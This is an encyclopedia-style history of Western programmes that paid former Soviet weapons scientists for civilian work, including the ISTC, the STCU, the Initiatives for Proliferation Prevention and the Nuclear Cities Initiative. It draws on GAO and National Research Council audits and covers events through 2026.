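# Persuading scientists to avoid dangerous research: Soviet weapons scientists, other historical cases and AI

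## Why anyone tries to steer scientists away from research

Governments and scientists have repeatedly tried to keep researchers away from work they judged too dangerous. Many of these attempts concerned nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, or weapons of mass destruction (WMD). Others concerned experiments in biology and, more recently, artificial intelligence. One unusually large attempt, which was the subject of many official audits, began when the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991 and Western governments saw that tens of thousands of people who knew how to make WMD were losing their incomes.

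### The crisis of Soviet science

The Soviet government had paid for almost all research in the country, and most of that funding ended when the government collapsed. State funding for science fell 75 percent between 1991 and 1994, according to Deborah Yarsike Ball, an analyst at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory who had surveyed Russian scientists on their willingness to work abroad. She gave the figure in a December 2004 lecture covered in the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue*. Loren Graham wrote in *Science in the New Russia* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2003) that Russia's science budget fell roughly tenfold from 1991 to 1999. He added that thousands of the best scientists emigrated and that some people spoke of the death of Russian science.

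A committee visited the institutes for the National Research Council's *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996). It recorded that at the Ioffe Institute in St. Petersburg, salaries rose from 25 percent of spending in 1991 to 65 percent in 1995, while research and equipment fell from 40–50 percent to 5–7 percent. The director thought his whole budget had shrunk to about 5 percent of its 1991 value in real terms, though the committee could not tell what he had included, and severe inflation made all such comparisons rough. Pay was low even with the larger share going to salaries. The usual estimate for a mid-level researcher was 100 dollars a month, and the money often came months late. An institute that won an outside contract rarely raised anyone's pay, because it paid back wages first.

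The nuclear weapons laboratories had more to lose. They were in the closed nuclear cities, ten towns with restricted entry that the Soviet state had built around its nuclear weapons facilities and kept well supplied by Soviet standards. The two design laboratories, at Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70, were roughly the counterparts of Los Alamos and Livermore in the United States. Managers at Arzamas-16 told the National Research Council that the state was now giving them about a quarter of what it had given before 1991.

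The Office of Technology Assessment's *Proliferation and the Former Soviet Union* (1994), a study for the US Congress, describes daily life at the two laboratories in more detail. Superiors told scientists to grow vegetables to supplement their food. In late spring 1993 neither laboratory paid its staff for two months. Employees held protest rallies in late June, and the payments resumed. That summer a Doctor of Sciences, a rank that takes several more years of research than a Western doctorate, earned less than a railway conductor. Younger staff took this hardest because they had never known the camaraderie and sense of patriotic purpose of the laboratories' early days.

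Western governments feared a brain drain. The phrase usually means the emigration of educated people, but in the debate over Soviet weapons it meant the movement of weapons expertise to other states or groups. A scientist could contribute to it by emigrating, working remotely or teaching.

The evidence that former Soviet weapons scientists were taking their expertise abroad was thin, and some of it came from people who needed money. In December 1992 Russian authorities arrested more than 50 rocket scientists from the Makeyev design bureau at a Moscow airport, on their way to highly paid jobs in North Korea. The Office of Technology Assessment somewhat suspected a sting operation, because all the travellers had obtained visas and were arrested just as they were about to leave. In June 1993 Vladimir Belugin, the scientific director of Arzamas-16, claimed that Iraq had offered his laboratory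 $2 billion for a warhead. He made the claim after a rally over unpaid wages and gave no confirmation. Three months earlier he had said that the laboratory had not lost a single worker, despite approaches from the Middle East. By mid-1994 the Office of Technology Assessment knew of no confirmed case in which nuclear expertise had moved to a state seeking the bomb. It gave more credence to reports that China, which already had nuclear weapons, was hiring Russian missile experts at about $24,000 a year. Some of them apparently worked from Russia by email.

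Governments understandably acted on little evidence. Soviet weapons scientists were paid so poorly that the temptation to work for someone else was obvious, a successful recruitment would probably stay secret, and even one could do very great harm.

### How many scientists there were

Nobody knew how many people the problem involved, partly because it was hard to decide whom to count. Here, a former weapons scientist is a scientist, engineer or technician who worked on the design, production or testing of WMD or, usually, of the missiles that deliver them. Most employees of the weapons complex did not do such work.

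The Office of Technology Assessment put the nuclear complex's workforce at up to 1 million. It said that fewer had vital technical knowledge or direct access to nuclear materials, but not how many. The biological programme was smaller and better hidden, and much of it operated behind Biopreparat, a nominally civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. *Biological Weapons* (2000), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, gives a figure of 60,000 employees in about 50 institutes by the late 1980s, which comes from one man, Biopreparat's former deputy chief. The report also cites an estimate by an official of the Science Centers that perhaps 5,000 senior scientists posed a significant risk and another 10,000 people had relevant skills. The Science Centers were intergovernmental bodies that by then were paying former weapons scientists to do civilian research.

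The broadest count, in the GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), also includes chemical weapons and missile specialists. Science Center officials estimated that 30,000 to 75,000 senior scientists had worked on all these weapons when the Soviet Union collapsed. The estimate excludes thousands of junior scientists and technicians, and the GAO warned that precise figures did not exist.

Estimates of the number of senior Soviet weapons scientists vary so widely that it is hard to judge any programme. By the end of 2000, the United States had funded work for about 9,700 senior scientists through the Science Centers, which is nearly a third of the total by the low estimate and about 13 percent by the high one.

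Even if the high estimate was right, money could plausibly have addressed the problem. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, 300 to 400 dollars a month would have given a scientist in the region a livable salary in May 1994. Paying that to every senior weapons scientist in the former Soviet Union would have cost between 108 million and 360 million dollars a year, excluding equipment and overheads. Congress was already providing 400 million dollars a year for dismantling Soviet weapons and related projects.

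### Why people mattered as well as materials

Governments can lock up plutonium, inspectors can weigh it, and a state without it cannot build a plutonium bomb. Much of the physics is already in print, so why worry about the physicists too?

The usual answer is tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practice and find hard to pass on in writing. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, contrasted it with explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols, copy and send to strangers. They argued from the history of nuclear weapons and designers' recollections that tacit knowledge is crucial to making such weapons. The physicists of the Manhattan Project had not expected this. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller against joining Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy, as MacKenzie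 and Spinardi recounted in The Independent. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them for engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated.

*Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (Dennis, 2013), an article for a CIA journal, describes the first tests by the United States' second weapons laboratory, set up at Livermore in 1952. Its designers were able and had access to everything Los Alamos had written down, but their first two nuclear tests failed. One explosion was so weak that it left the tower holding the device standing. Livermore had deliberately chosen new materials and designs unlike those of Los Alamos, which must explain some of the failure. Still, the case shows how little a complete set of documents guaranteed, even within one country and with full security clearance.

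Dennis also reported that the American laboratories need about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapons designer, and that the United States had only about 50 such designers at the height of the Cold War. If the Soviet number was anything like that, a foreign government would have needed very few recruits, provided that it found the right ones. (It would have needed others as well. The people who machined the parts and assembled the weapons had tacit knowledge of their own.)

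MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if design work stopped and no new generation learned the craft, nuclear weapons would in an important though qualified sense have been "uninvented", and anyone who wanted them again would have to repeat part of the invention. Dennis thought that a programme without tacit knowledge would fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but he did not think that the lack would stop it. Tacit knowledge can also become less necessary. The polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, at first worked only in laboratories that had a technician with the necessary hands-on skill, but manufacturers later built that skill into a machine that laboratories can buy. Keeping skilled people out of a project therefore delays it, and the length of the delay depends on how much of their skill has already been built into equipment.

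Another objection is that governments may have been watching the wrong people. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, noted that the mass exodus of Soviet scientists to hostile states never happened, although Libya, North Korea and Pakistan were all building nuclear programmes at the time. She argued that states that succeed almost never recruit foreigners for any significant part of the work. Instead, they send their own scientists abroad to train, often nominally for civilian energy work, and then bring them home. By 2003 Russia had trained hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers at its reactor sites, while American programmes concentrated on Russians who might leave. If Carrigan is right, tacit knowledge mattered as much as officials believed in 1992, but they paid too little attention to the foreign students who came to acquire it.

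### Three different requests

People who discuss dangerous research often fail to distinguish between three requests one might make of a scientist: not to work for a certain employer, not to do a certain kind of research, and not to publish a certain result.

Western governments mostly asked Russian bomb designers not to work for certain employers. The designers could make warheads for Russia, which was going to keep its arsenal anyway, but not for Iraq or North Korea. Some people in the United States disliked helping laboratories whose weapons might again be aimed at their country, and the Office of Technology Assessment took the objection seriously. But it noted that most observers thought it more dangerous for the designers to take their expertise to a state that did not yet have such weapons.

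Asking that nobody do the research at all is a much larger request. It covers every employer, including one's own government, and it requires a line between the forbidden work and harmless related work. That line is hard to draw in biology. The GAO pointed out that the same equipment can make vaccines and biological weapons, and that work on treating an infection can also help someone who wants to spread it. The request is also vulnerable to what writers on the subject call replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the work if one researcher declined it. Losing the only qualified recruit is a serious setback for a foreign weapons programme, but research that ten laboratories can pursue continues even if nine of them stop.

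Asking a scientist not to publish comes later, when the scientist already has the result. It limits the spread of explicit knowledge, which can be written down, but doesn't change who has the tacit knowledge that comes from practice. Withholding a result therefore protects most when a competent stranger could act on the written account alone, and it should matter less when success depends on years of practice.

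A programme can satisfy one of these requests while working against another. For example, a former biological weapons scientist who took an American grant and turned down an offer from Iran had done what Washington wanted in his choice of employer. But the GAO warned that the same grant might maintain or even improve his ability to make offensive weapons, and that the programme's safeguards would not prevent him from later using those skills at one of the Russian military institutes that remained closed to American visitors.

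### Methods and terms

Governments and scientists have tried different methods for different requests. Grants and new civilian jobs are mainly meant to keep scientists from working for the wrong employer. So are the offers and threats that governments have made to weapons scientists in other countries, sometimes backed with force. Publication restraint ranges from a private agreement among colleagues to an official request to a journal. A moratorium is an agreed temporary halt to a defined kind of research. Refusal means that a scientist declines the work, either alone or in a public pledge with others.

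Engagement means paying scientists for temporary civilian projects while they keep their posts, often at the institute where they used to design weapons. Redirection means moving them permanently out of weapons work and into civilian jobs. An engaged scientist can return to weapons work when the grant ends, or during weeks it doesn't cover. The founders of the International Science and Technology Center, the Science Center in Moscow, made redirection a goal in their 1992 agreement, under which weapons scientists were to turn their talents to other activities and find civilian employment. But the Science Centers mostly paid for engagement, in projects that ran from six months to somewhat more than three years, according to the GAO.

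## Research grants for former Soviet weapons scientists

American weapons designers were among the first to try to help their counterparts in the former Soviet Union. They already knew some of them from a joint 1988 experiment on verifying nuclear tests and from technical talks on two treaties limiting such tests. Almost as soon as the Soviet Union broke up, laboratories on both sides began quiet exchange visits with Washington's approval. Alessi and Lehman (1998), in *Science in the Pursuit of Peace*, wrote that the visits helped the US government understand how Russian weapons scientists were living, but that the laboratories had no means of supporting them on a significant scale. Germany's early interest in the problem brought in the European Union, and Japan joined too. Soon these governments and Russia were negotiating the terms of the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC).

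Lehman is a former American arms control official who has chaired the ISTC's governing board for many years, so he is not a neutral source, but he and Alessi were frank about the center's slow start. Negotiators had nearly finished the agreement by mid-1992, when the text went for translation into all the official languages of the European Union. The delay was fairly short, but by the end of it President Boris Yeltsin and the Russian parliament were in open conflict. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia signed the agreement in November 1992, and the parliament refused to consider it.

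The founders set up the office anyway. Glenn Schweitzer of the US National Academy of Sciences became the first director. Russia's Ministry of Atomic Energy, whose scientists had the most to gain, gave him rooms in one of its Moscow institutes. His staff wrote the procedures and prepared proposals so that they could start paying scientists as soon as the Russian government let them. The government gave permission after Yeltsin's conflict with the parliament ended in late 1993, and the governing board first met in March 1994. According to *International Science and Technology Center (ISTC)*, a profile by the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, the agreement took effect only provisionally, pending ratification by the new parliament, the Duma. As of 1998 the Duma had still not approved it.

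In 1993 the United States, Canada, Sweden and Ukraine agreed to set up a similar body in Kyiv, the Science and Technology Center in Ukraine (STCU). It began funding projects in 1995 and followed nearly the same procedure as the ISTC. By March 2001 funders had put $283 million into projects through the Moscow center and $45 million through the one in Kyiv, by the GAO's count. The United States was the largest funder of both, having paid about 45 percent of the project money in Moscow and about 72 percent in Kyiv. The European Union paid another 35 percent in Moscow.

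### From proposal to payment

One ISTC project, 884-2p, took place at Vector, a virology institute in Siberia that had belonged to Biopreparat. It began in October 1999 and was due to last two years. Vector's virologists compared the genomes of several poxviruses, including monkeypox and variola, the virus that causes smallpox. The project cost $362,880, according to *Defense Threat Reduction Agency*, the National Academies' account of the Pentagon agency that sponsored the work. All ISTC projects followed the same basic procedure, but the American part of the review described here applied to projects that the State Department funded. The GAO did not examine how other American agencies chose theirs.

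To start a project, the scientists submitted a proposal with a detailed workplan and the name, specialty and experience of each participant. Most of them had never competed for a grant, and the ISTC's project managers spent a good deal of time teaching them to write internationally competitive proposals. The ISTC also encouraged them to name a Western collaborator.

The institute then submitted the proposal to its own government, where the responsible Russian agency had to approve it. The government also certified that the people listed as senior weapons scientists had enough expertise to pose a proliferation risk. The GAO pointed out that the State Department could not verify this independently. American reviewers favoured teams with many weapons scientists, so institutes had a reason to exaggerate their staff's experience. The government that vouched for the scientists also stood to gain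 from the grants.

The proposal then went to the ISTC, whose staff checked its technical quality and the involvement of weapons scientists before circulating it to the governments on the board. Each government applied its own criteria. The Americans reviewed about 1,000 proposals a year from the two Science Centers. Scientists from the US national laboratories and elsewhere judged the research. Officials from the State, Defense and Energy Departments looked for conflicts with American policy, such as funding an institute that was also working with Iranian scientists in a sensitive field. They also asked whether the research itself could contribute to weapons. They rejected a proposal for a rocket that could launch several satellites at once because the same technology could launch several warheads.

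In 1996 the United States required that 60 percent of a project's staff have weapons-related experience, according to the National Research Council. By 2001 the officials who reviewed projects were recommending against any in which fewer than half the scientists were former *senior* weapons scientists. The percentage was lower but fewer people counted toward it, so it is hard to say whether the rule had become stricter or looser. Alessi and Lehman wrote that colleagues without a weapons background were welcome because they could help the weapons scientists with research outside their usual fields.

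The board met two or three times a year and decided by consensus, so a member could block a project even if another government was paying for it. Once the board approved a project, the ISTC settled the details with the institute and the work began.

The ISTC paid each participant directly into a personal bank account. Around 2000, a senior weapons scientist received 20 to 22 dollars a day, tax free, when the average wage was about 4 dollars a day in Russia and 2 dollars in Ukraine. The institute got no more than 10 percent of the project's cost, for overheads such as heat and electricity. The rest of the budget paid for computers, chemicals, glassware and travel to conferences.

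In return the scientists sent the ISTC technical and financial reports, which in the mid-1990s were due every quarter. The National Research Council thought proper monitoring also required regular contact and at least one visit a year. In 1996 each project manager already monitored about 16 projects, and the number was rising. The Pentagon carried out separate financial and technical audits. In 2001 the GAO looked at 35 projects at nine institutes in Russia and Ukraine and found that the Science Centers were following their monitoring procedures and dealing with the problems auditors raised.

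But the monitoring covered only the time the grants paid for. In 2000, three-quarters of the senior scientists on American-funded projects worked on them for four and a half months or less, and some for only a few days. The project agreements did not allow auditors to track what the scientists did for the rest of the year. Even so, at the usual rate, a scientist earned roughly $2,000 for four and a half months of weekdays, about twice what an average Russian worker made in a year.

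The Vector team concluded that variola is less closely related to monkeypox than to some other poxviruses. In a later, larger project, Vector's scientists worked with the US Centers for Disease Control and found that the two viruses differ so much genetically that a smallpox-like disease is unlikely to emerge from monkeypox. This research was clearly useful to public health, but it also kept people at a former weapons institute in practice with the genetics of smallpox. The GAO's warning that biological grants could preserve dangerous skills applied to work like this.

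### Why the founders designed it this way

The ISTC's founders paid scientists directly because a Russian institute that received outside money usually had to settle back wages and other bills first. Direct payments avoided both the institute's costs and Russian tax, so Alessi and Lehman argued that a dollar went much further through the ISTC than through other programmes in Russia. The Russian government bore part of the cost by giving up the tax, providing the ISTC's offices and local staff, and remaining responsible for the scientists' health care and housing and the institutes' upkeep.

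Former Soviet weapons institutes often could not afford the upkeep of their buildings. One was the State Research Center for Applied Microbiology at Obolensk, south of Moscow, a former Biopreparat institute whose staff had worked with dangerous strains of microbes for the military. When members of a National Research Council committee visited, they found half-occupied buildings and grounds overgrown with dandelions. The main laboratory was only about 20 years old, but it was poorly lit and its safety doors needed repair. Grants went mainly to individuals, so they would not pay for such repairs.

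The founders left scientists in their institutes partly because they had almost nowhere else to go. The Russian economy offered few jobs to people who wanted to leave a closed city, and the staff of Arzamas-16 seemed to prefer keeping the laboratory at its full size and the city closed, even though this meant less money for everyone. Virologists and laser physicists also needed laboratories, which the institutes had. According to the National Research Council, the founders recognised that a year or two of support would not move scientists permanently into new careers. They wanted to give people something else to do while Russian science found new sources of money.

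The GAO noted in 1995 that most ISTC scientists still belonged to institutes that did weapons work, and that some might be doing such work in the time their grants did not cover. Newspapers that had seen a draft of the GAO's report wrote that American money might be supporting Russian nuclear and nerve gas research. ISTC officials denied this and added that their goal had never been to stop all weapons work in the former Soviet Union. The National Research Council's committee found no evidence that ISTC money was supporting military work.

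That finding rebuts the newspapers, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. If a foreign grant pays for half of a weapons designer's time, his institute can afford to keep him for the other half, and the institute decides what he does then. The ISTC's defenders could only reply that he was less dangerous working for Russia than for Iraq.

The agreements that set up both Science Centers required the host country's consent, and the centers probably could not have worked without it. Foreign visitors to Arzamas-16 had to apply months ahead and get approval from the Ministry of Atomic Energy. Some officials there still worried that ISTC staff from countries without nuclear weapons were looking for secrets during audits. Alessi and Lehman also thought that treating Russia as an equal partner protected the ISTC from the charge that it was an American scheme to exploit a weakened country. In their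 account, the ISTC kept working when other joint programmes froze, for example during Yeltsin's illnesses.

In exchange, the Russian government could decide whom the programme reached. According to the GAO, four biological weapons institutes under the Ministry of Defense had not submitted any proposals by 2001. These were among the institutes Western governments knew least about, and nobody outside Russia could offer their scientists a grant.

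The International Science Foundation, set up by the financier George Soros, gave small grants to more than 28,000 scientists in the former Soviet Union, choosing them by their publication record rather than their weapons background. Anyone could check that record without relying on a ministry's word about secret work. But the test was better suited to a charity that wanted to save Soviet science than to a government worried about bombs, because a weapons designer who had spent his career on classified projects might have published very little.

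### The 1996 assessment

After two years of grants, the National Research Council's committee concluded that the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) had met its primary objective of giving weapons scientists other work. By March 1996 about 12,500 scientists and engineers had received some salary from it, and on average the grants covered half of a researcher's time. Committee members visited 13 institutes, met about 100 scientists and thought the research was good. One grantee told them, with some surprise, that the ISTC was not corrupt. At Arzamas-16, where some 1,200 people worked on about 50 projects, the members saw a laser method for finding leaks in gas pipelines and a container for transporting explosives.

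The committee was less impressed by the ISTC's efforts to prepare scientists for a market economy. Researchers generally expected customers to want whatever they had already made. The committee was also disappointed by Western collaborators, many of whom enthusiastically backed a proposal and then visited only briefly, perhaps once a year. It considered regular contact with foreign colleagues one of the best protections against an offer from a hostile government.

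Most of the evidence came from people who were receiving grants or hoped to. The committee did not compare funded institutes with similar unfunded ones, so it could not tell how many scientists would have stayed without the grants. It looked for signs of emigration and found no data showing that anyone with crucial weapons expertise had gone to a hostile state. It credited the ISTC only with contributing to this, and gave two other reasons: the Russian government still controlled the movements of people with security clearances, and most scientists wanted to work in their own country.

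The distribution of the grants makes the ISTC's contribution even harder to judge. The two nuclear design laboratories received the most grants. It made sense to start there, because they employed the people whose knowledge was most dangerous. But the committee thought that scientists at Arzamas-16 were less likely than others to be lured away, because the city was remote and the state controlled who left it. Much of the money therefore went to people who would have found it hard to leave.

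The National Research Council committee also did not think that grants could stop a determined spy. It warned in its conclusion that one or two people like Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who passed Manhattan Project secrets to the Soviet Union, could do serious damage without emigrating. A scientist could give information away on a foreign trip or over the internet. The committee thought the realistic aim was to weaken the incentive to do so.

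### Former biological weapons institutes

Only 7 percent of the scientists on ISTC grants in the mid-1990s had a background in chemical or biological weapons, which the National Research Council thought far too few given the threat. The Obolensk institute had received five grants totaling a little over $900,000, for work on vaccines, biological pesticides and the cleanup of oil pollution. Its staff had fallen to 1,350, half the number in 1990, and many of its best scientists had left. Their former colleagues did not know where they had gone, or would not say. The council's committee had the impression, but no proof, that they had moved to Western countries or taken other jobs in Russia.

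Biological institutes were harder to help than nuclear ones. Offensive and defensive research look almost the same until the last stages of making a weapon, and the Russian government had not acknowledged in any detail what individual institutes had done. Large Western drug companies stayed away, partly because the institutes' buildings did not meet American manufacturing standards.

The Pentagon expanded its work with these institutes in 1997, beginning with eight pilot projects at Vector and Obolensk that the US National Academy of Sciences helped to develop. By 2000 it had committed more than $30 million to biological cooperation with Russia, and by 2011 the total was $71.2 million, according to the National Academies. Some of this money paid for research. In one project at Vector, chemists and virologists searched for drugs against poxviruses, and an expedition to northern Siberia took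 samples from the bodies of people thought to have died of smallpox. The samples contained viral DNA but no live virus. The Pentagon also paid for fences, guarded entrances and secure storage for dangerous microbes, which the ISTC's early grants to individuals had not covered.

By 2002 foreign funding made up more than a quarter of Vector's budget, according to the National Academies' *State Research Center of Virology and Biotechnology Vector*. American officials also valued the grant programme because, as the State Department reported in *Combating Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, it had given the United States more access to several of the main civilian facilities in the former Soviet weapons programme.

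This cooperation was shrinking before Russia left the ISTC. The Pentagon's yearly commitments had fallen to about $1.5 million by 2011, and important Russian ministries did not accept a foreign defence department as a legitimate partner in civilian biology. The Pentagon planned to work through other American organisations that the Russians would find more acceptable.

### Russia's withdrawal and the move to Kazakhstan

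On 11 August 2010 President Dmitry Medvedev signed a decree confirming that Russia intended to leave the ISTC. The ISTC gave $25.5 million to more than 11,000 scientists that year, and 342 of its 448 continuing projects were in Russia, according to NTI. A formal notice of withdrawal would have given the Moscow headquarters at most six months to close. The parties instead agreed that Russia would leave slowly, so that Russian scientists could finish their projects. In December 2012 the board was still asking Russia to let institutes keep equipment from the ISTC without paying tax or customs duty on it.

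The Moscow office closed in July 2015. That December the remaining members signed a new agreement in Astana, the capital of Kazakhstan, which became the ISTC's official host. They also widened its purpose to addressing the spread of dangerous chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge and materials anywhere in the world, according to the ISTC's *Fact Sheet*.

Much of the ISTC's work is now training. It opened a biosafety training centre in Tajikistan in 2013 and held a workshop for 218 specialists at a Kazakh centre for infectious diseases in 2014. Later it organised meetings on nuclear safety for African countries and, in 2019, helped plan an exercise in Lebanon to prepare for terrorism with unconventional weapons. It still funds research, though some of it has no obvious connection to weapons. In December 2025 its board approved three Japanese-funded projects, one on how wild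 cereals adapt to radioactive contamination and two on producing hydrogen.

In an October 2025 presentation, *Kazakhstan*, the ISTC's executive director put its totals at more than 4,700 projects, about $1.5 billion and 85,000 scientists (Angelieva, 2025). These figures are hard to reconcile with those in the National Research Council's *The Unique U.S.-Russian Relationship in Biological Science and Biotechnology* (2013), which were about 2,760 projects, $860 million and 74,000 participants. If both sets are right and count the same things, the ISTC added more than 1,900 projects and some $640 million after Russia, where most of its work took place, withdrew, yet it reached only 11,000 more people. It may have changed what it counts. The totals also include people who never worked on weapons, because the projects always employed some.

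The STCU also continued beyond its original task. In September 2025 it held its 61st board meeting, in Moldova, according to Euromaidan Press' *Trump cuts US from nuclear non-proliferation center* (2026). On 7 January 2026 President Donald Trump ordered American agencies to stop participating in and funding 66 international organisations. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) gives as the reason that they no longer served American interests. The full list, in the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), includes the STCU but not the ISTC.

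The United States therefore appears to have remained in the ISTC while leaving its sister organisation. In late April 2026 the ISTC's *Governing Board Members* still listed an American representative. The list is undated and could be a few months old, but it includes a Kazakh representative who joined the board only in August 2025. Trump's order also allowed for further withdrawals, since his review of other organisations was still under way.

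## Turning weapons work into permanent civilian jobs

Besides funding the Science Centers, the United States set up its own redirection programmes in the 1990s. Their aim was for former weapons scientists to earn their living by selling civilian products instead of relying on grants. The Defense Department tried to convert weapons plants. The Energy Department, which owns the American nuclear weapons laboratories, started the Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention (IPP) in 1994 and the Nuclear Cities Initiative in 1998.

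In *Politics, bureaucracy, and the proliferation of nuclear knowledge* (2011), the political scientist Sharon Weiner wrote that the United States spent more than $1.2 billion between 1991 and 2008 to keep Soviet weapons expertise from spreading, including its grants through the Science Centers. The money paid thousands of people temporary salaries, but few of the attempts to create jobs or convert institutes succeeded.

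### Converting weapons plants

The Defense Department paired Russian weapons plants with American companies to help them make civilian products. Under its usual purchasing rule, it chose the lowest bidder when it had no established supplier. That rule makes sense when a buyer can describe exactly what it wants, but the companies chosen here often knew little about defence conversion or Russia, and many projects failed, as Weiner explained in *Retooling Efforts to Stop the Proliferation of WMD Expertise*, an Arms Control Association article adapted from her book.

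The Russians had also expected high-technology projects that would use their employees' skills, but many of the American companies made simple consumer goods. One scientist compared this to asking the weapons designers at Los Alamos to make diapers.

Most of the plants that wanted to convert made conventional weapons. The department accepted them instead of looking for plants that had worked on WMD, so even a successful conversion did little to keep WMD expertise from spreading. Congress noticed this and began to doubt that the spending helped national security. One of the department's two conversion programmes closed in the mid-1990s. The other lost much of its funding and then closed too.

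### The Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention

The Energy Department wanted the IPP to supplement scientists' pay in the short term and create private-sector jobs for them in the long term. According to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007), the IPP had 929 projects at about 200 institutes by October 2007, including drafts and finished projects. The department had spent about $309 million on the program by then. More than 80 percent of the projects focused on Russian institutes.

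Almost half of the projects had no commercial partner. These projects put scientists at an American national laboratory in direct contact with a weapons institute, because the department wanted to reach people quickly. Later the department funded only projects in which an American company took part, and by 2007 there were 479 of these. It also had a category for business ventures that were supposed to support themselves, but this only ever included three projects, the last of which ended in 2001.

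A scientist at one of the American laboratories wrote the proposal for each project with a company, although the idea sometimes came from the company or the foreign institute. The scientist listed the participants and sorted them into three groups: those with direct experience of WMD, those with experience of the underlying technologies, and those with neither. The company signed a cooperative research agreement with the laboratory and had to match the government's contribution in cash or in kind, for example with its employees' time.

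The company also had to join the United States Industry Coalition, a consortium that checked whether each proposal had commercial potential and at least the outline of a business plan. A board representing the laboratories then reviewed the proposal and sent it to the Energy Department, which consulted the State Department and other agencies before making the final decision.

Cost-sharing was sensible because a company that has to contribute something of its own has a reason to pick a product it can sell, whereas a laboratory may pick interesting research. But a company that contributed only its employees' time risked less than one that paid cash, so its participation was weaker evidence that the product would sell.

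No agreement between governments exempted IPP payments from foreign taxes, so the Energy Department paid participants through the Science Centers or the Civilian Research and Development Foundation, an American nonprofit. The institute sent its reports, samples or devices to the American laboratory, and the payment passed through up to seven offices and organisations. Scientists at nine of the 22 institutes that GAO interviewed had waited between three months and a year for their money. These delays were a serious fault in a programme based on the concern that scientists who were short of money might sell their skills.

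Projects could also stall when the American company was sold or went bankrupt. About three years into one project, to build collections of chemical compounds for industry, a larger firm bought the company and lost interest in the work. The project sat idle for three or four years and took eight years to finish. Another project, on neutralising radioactive waste, stopped when the company went bankrupt, and the laboratory needed two years to find a replacement. Partly because of such delays, the Energy Department had about $30 million in unspent IPP money in September 2007, more than Congress had provided for the program that year.

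Some projects did lead to products. *Written Testimony of Adam M. Scheinman* (2008), by a senior Energy Department official, lists land mine detectors, needle-free injectors, artificial limbs and radioactive isotopes for treating cancer. The department's own list of successes also included a method of repairing turbine blades, which the Paton Electric Welding Institute in Kyiv developed with Pratt and Whitney.

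### The Nuclear Cities Initiative

The Nuclear Cities Initiative had the wider aim of helping Russia shrink its nuclear weapons complex, as Russia had requested. About 760,000 people lived in the ten closed nuclear cities, and some 122,000 of them worked in the main nuclear enterprises. Russian officials said the cities would need 30,000 to 50,000 new jobs over the next several years, according to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2001).

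The two governments signed an agreement in September 1998, and the Energy Department began work in three cities: Sarov (formerly Arzamas-16), Snezhinsk (formerly Chelyabinsk-70) and Zheleznogorsk. The department could work only in the municipal part of each city, outside the secret institutes. The plan was to attract businesses to the municipal areas so that the restricted areas could gradually shrink. If relatives and friends of the weapons scientists found work there too, the scientists would have less reason to leave.

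After two years the initiative had 26 projects that employed about 370 people, mostly part-time. One project, the Open Computing Center in Sarov, accounted for about 40 percent of the work. The center came about because a Western manufacturer had sold 16 high-speed computers to the Sarov weapons institute in breach of American export law. The Russian Ministry of Atomic Energy agreed to move the computers to a new civilian center if the Energy Department helped pay for it.

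The center's programmers modelled oil and gas production, the strength of materials and biological molecules. Their main customer was the Los Alamos laboratory. A Los Alamos official said the laboratory had not benefited directly from the research, but the work made the programmers more attractive to Western businesses. An international bank had hired the center to develop electronic banking software on a trial basis, and an American software company signed a contract in March 2001 after training several of the programmers. But the center's director told GAO that his part-time employees still worked on weapons at the Sarov institute and drew salaries there.

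About half of the initiative's projects, including deliveries of medical equipment and school exchanges, were not meant to create jobs for weapons scientists. The Energy Department argued that these projects would make the cities more attractive to investors, but none of the business people GAO interviewed said the projects would make them more likely to invest. Russian officials also complained about these projects.

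The most promising project was at Avangard, a plant in Sarov that assembled and dismantled nuclear weapons. The Energy Department spent several hundred thousand dollars to open some of the plant's buildings to commercial use, and a Western company planned to make kidney dialysis supplies there. In early 2001 the company expected to employ about 150 of Avangard's weapons workers full-time, and perhaps 1,000 later. Moving them to full-time civilian work would have been redirection in the strict sense.

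The initiative never produced jobs on the scale Russia wanted. Because budgets were small and Russia limited access, its managers eventually concentrated on a few key projects. Weiner wrote in her Arms Control Association article that these projects failed and that officials then questioned the whole strategy. The initiative ended in 2006. According to GAO, it ended because the agreement with Russia expired and the governments did not renew it, while Scheinman said the Energy Department cancelled it and saved $10 million. Both accounts may be right, since the department could have cancelled the initiative by letting the agreement lapse.

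### Money that stayed in the United States

A large part of the money for both Energy Department programmes never reached the former Soviet Union. GAO's first audit of the IPP, *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999), covered 79 projects and 15 Russian defence institutes. It found that 63 percent of the money had been spent in the United States, according to a summary in Internet Scout's *Nuclear Nonproliferation*. Most of that share went to the Energy Department's own laboratories.

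The Nuclear Cities Initiative did even worse at first. By December 2000 it had spent $15.9 million, of which about $11.2 million, or 70 percent, stayed in the United States. The laboratories accounted for $10.7 million, and 41 percent of that was overhead. This overhead, about $4.4 million, was nearly as much as the $4.7 million the initiative spent on its activities in Russia.

The Energy Department described these as start-up costs and said they would fall as businesses invested their own money. Some of the spending was necessary, because somebody had to find projects, draft contracts with institutes in closed cities and check the work. But the overhead also included fees that some laboratories charged for arranging travel. The Savannah River Site normally had overhead of 37 percent on contracts but negotiated a rate of 11 percent for its Russian work, so the usual rates were evidently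 avoidable.

Russia's First Deputy Minister of Atomic Energy had expected his country to receive about 65 percent of the initiative's money and wanted to know where it had gone. He told GAO that the nuclear cities needed about 1,500 new jobs a year and that the lack of progress strengthened the position of Russian officials who thought the Americans had come to obtain weapons secrets.

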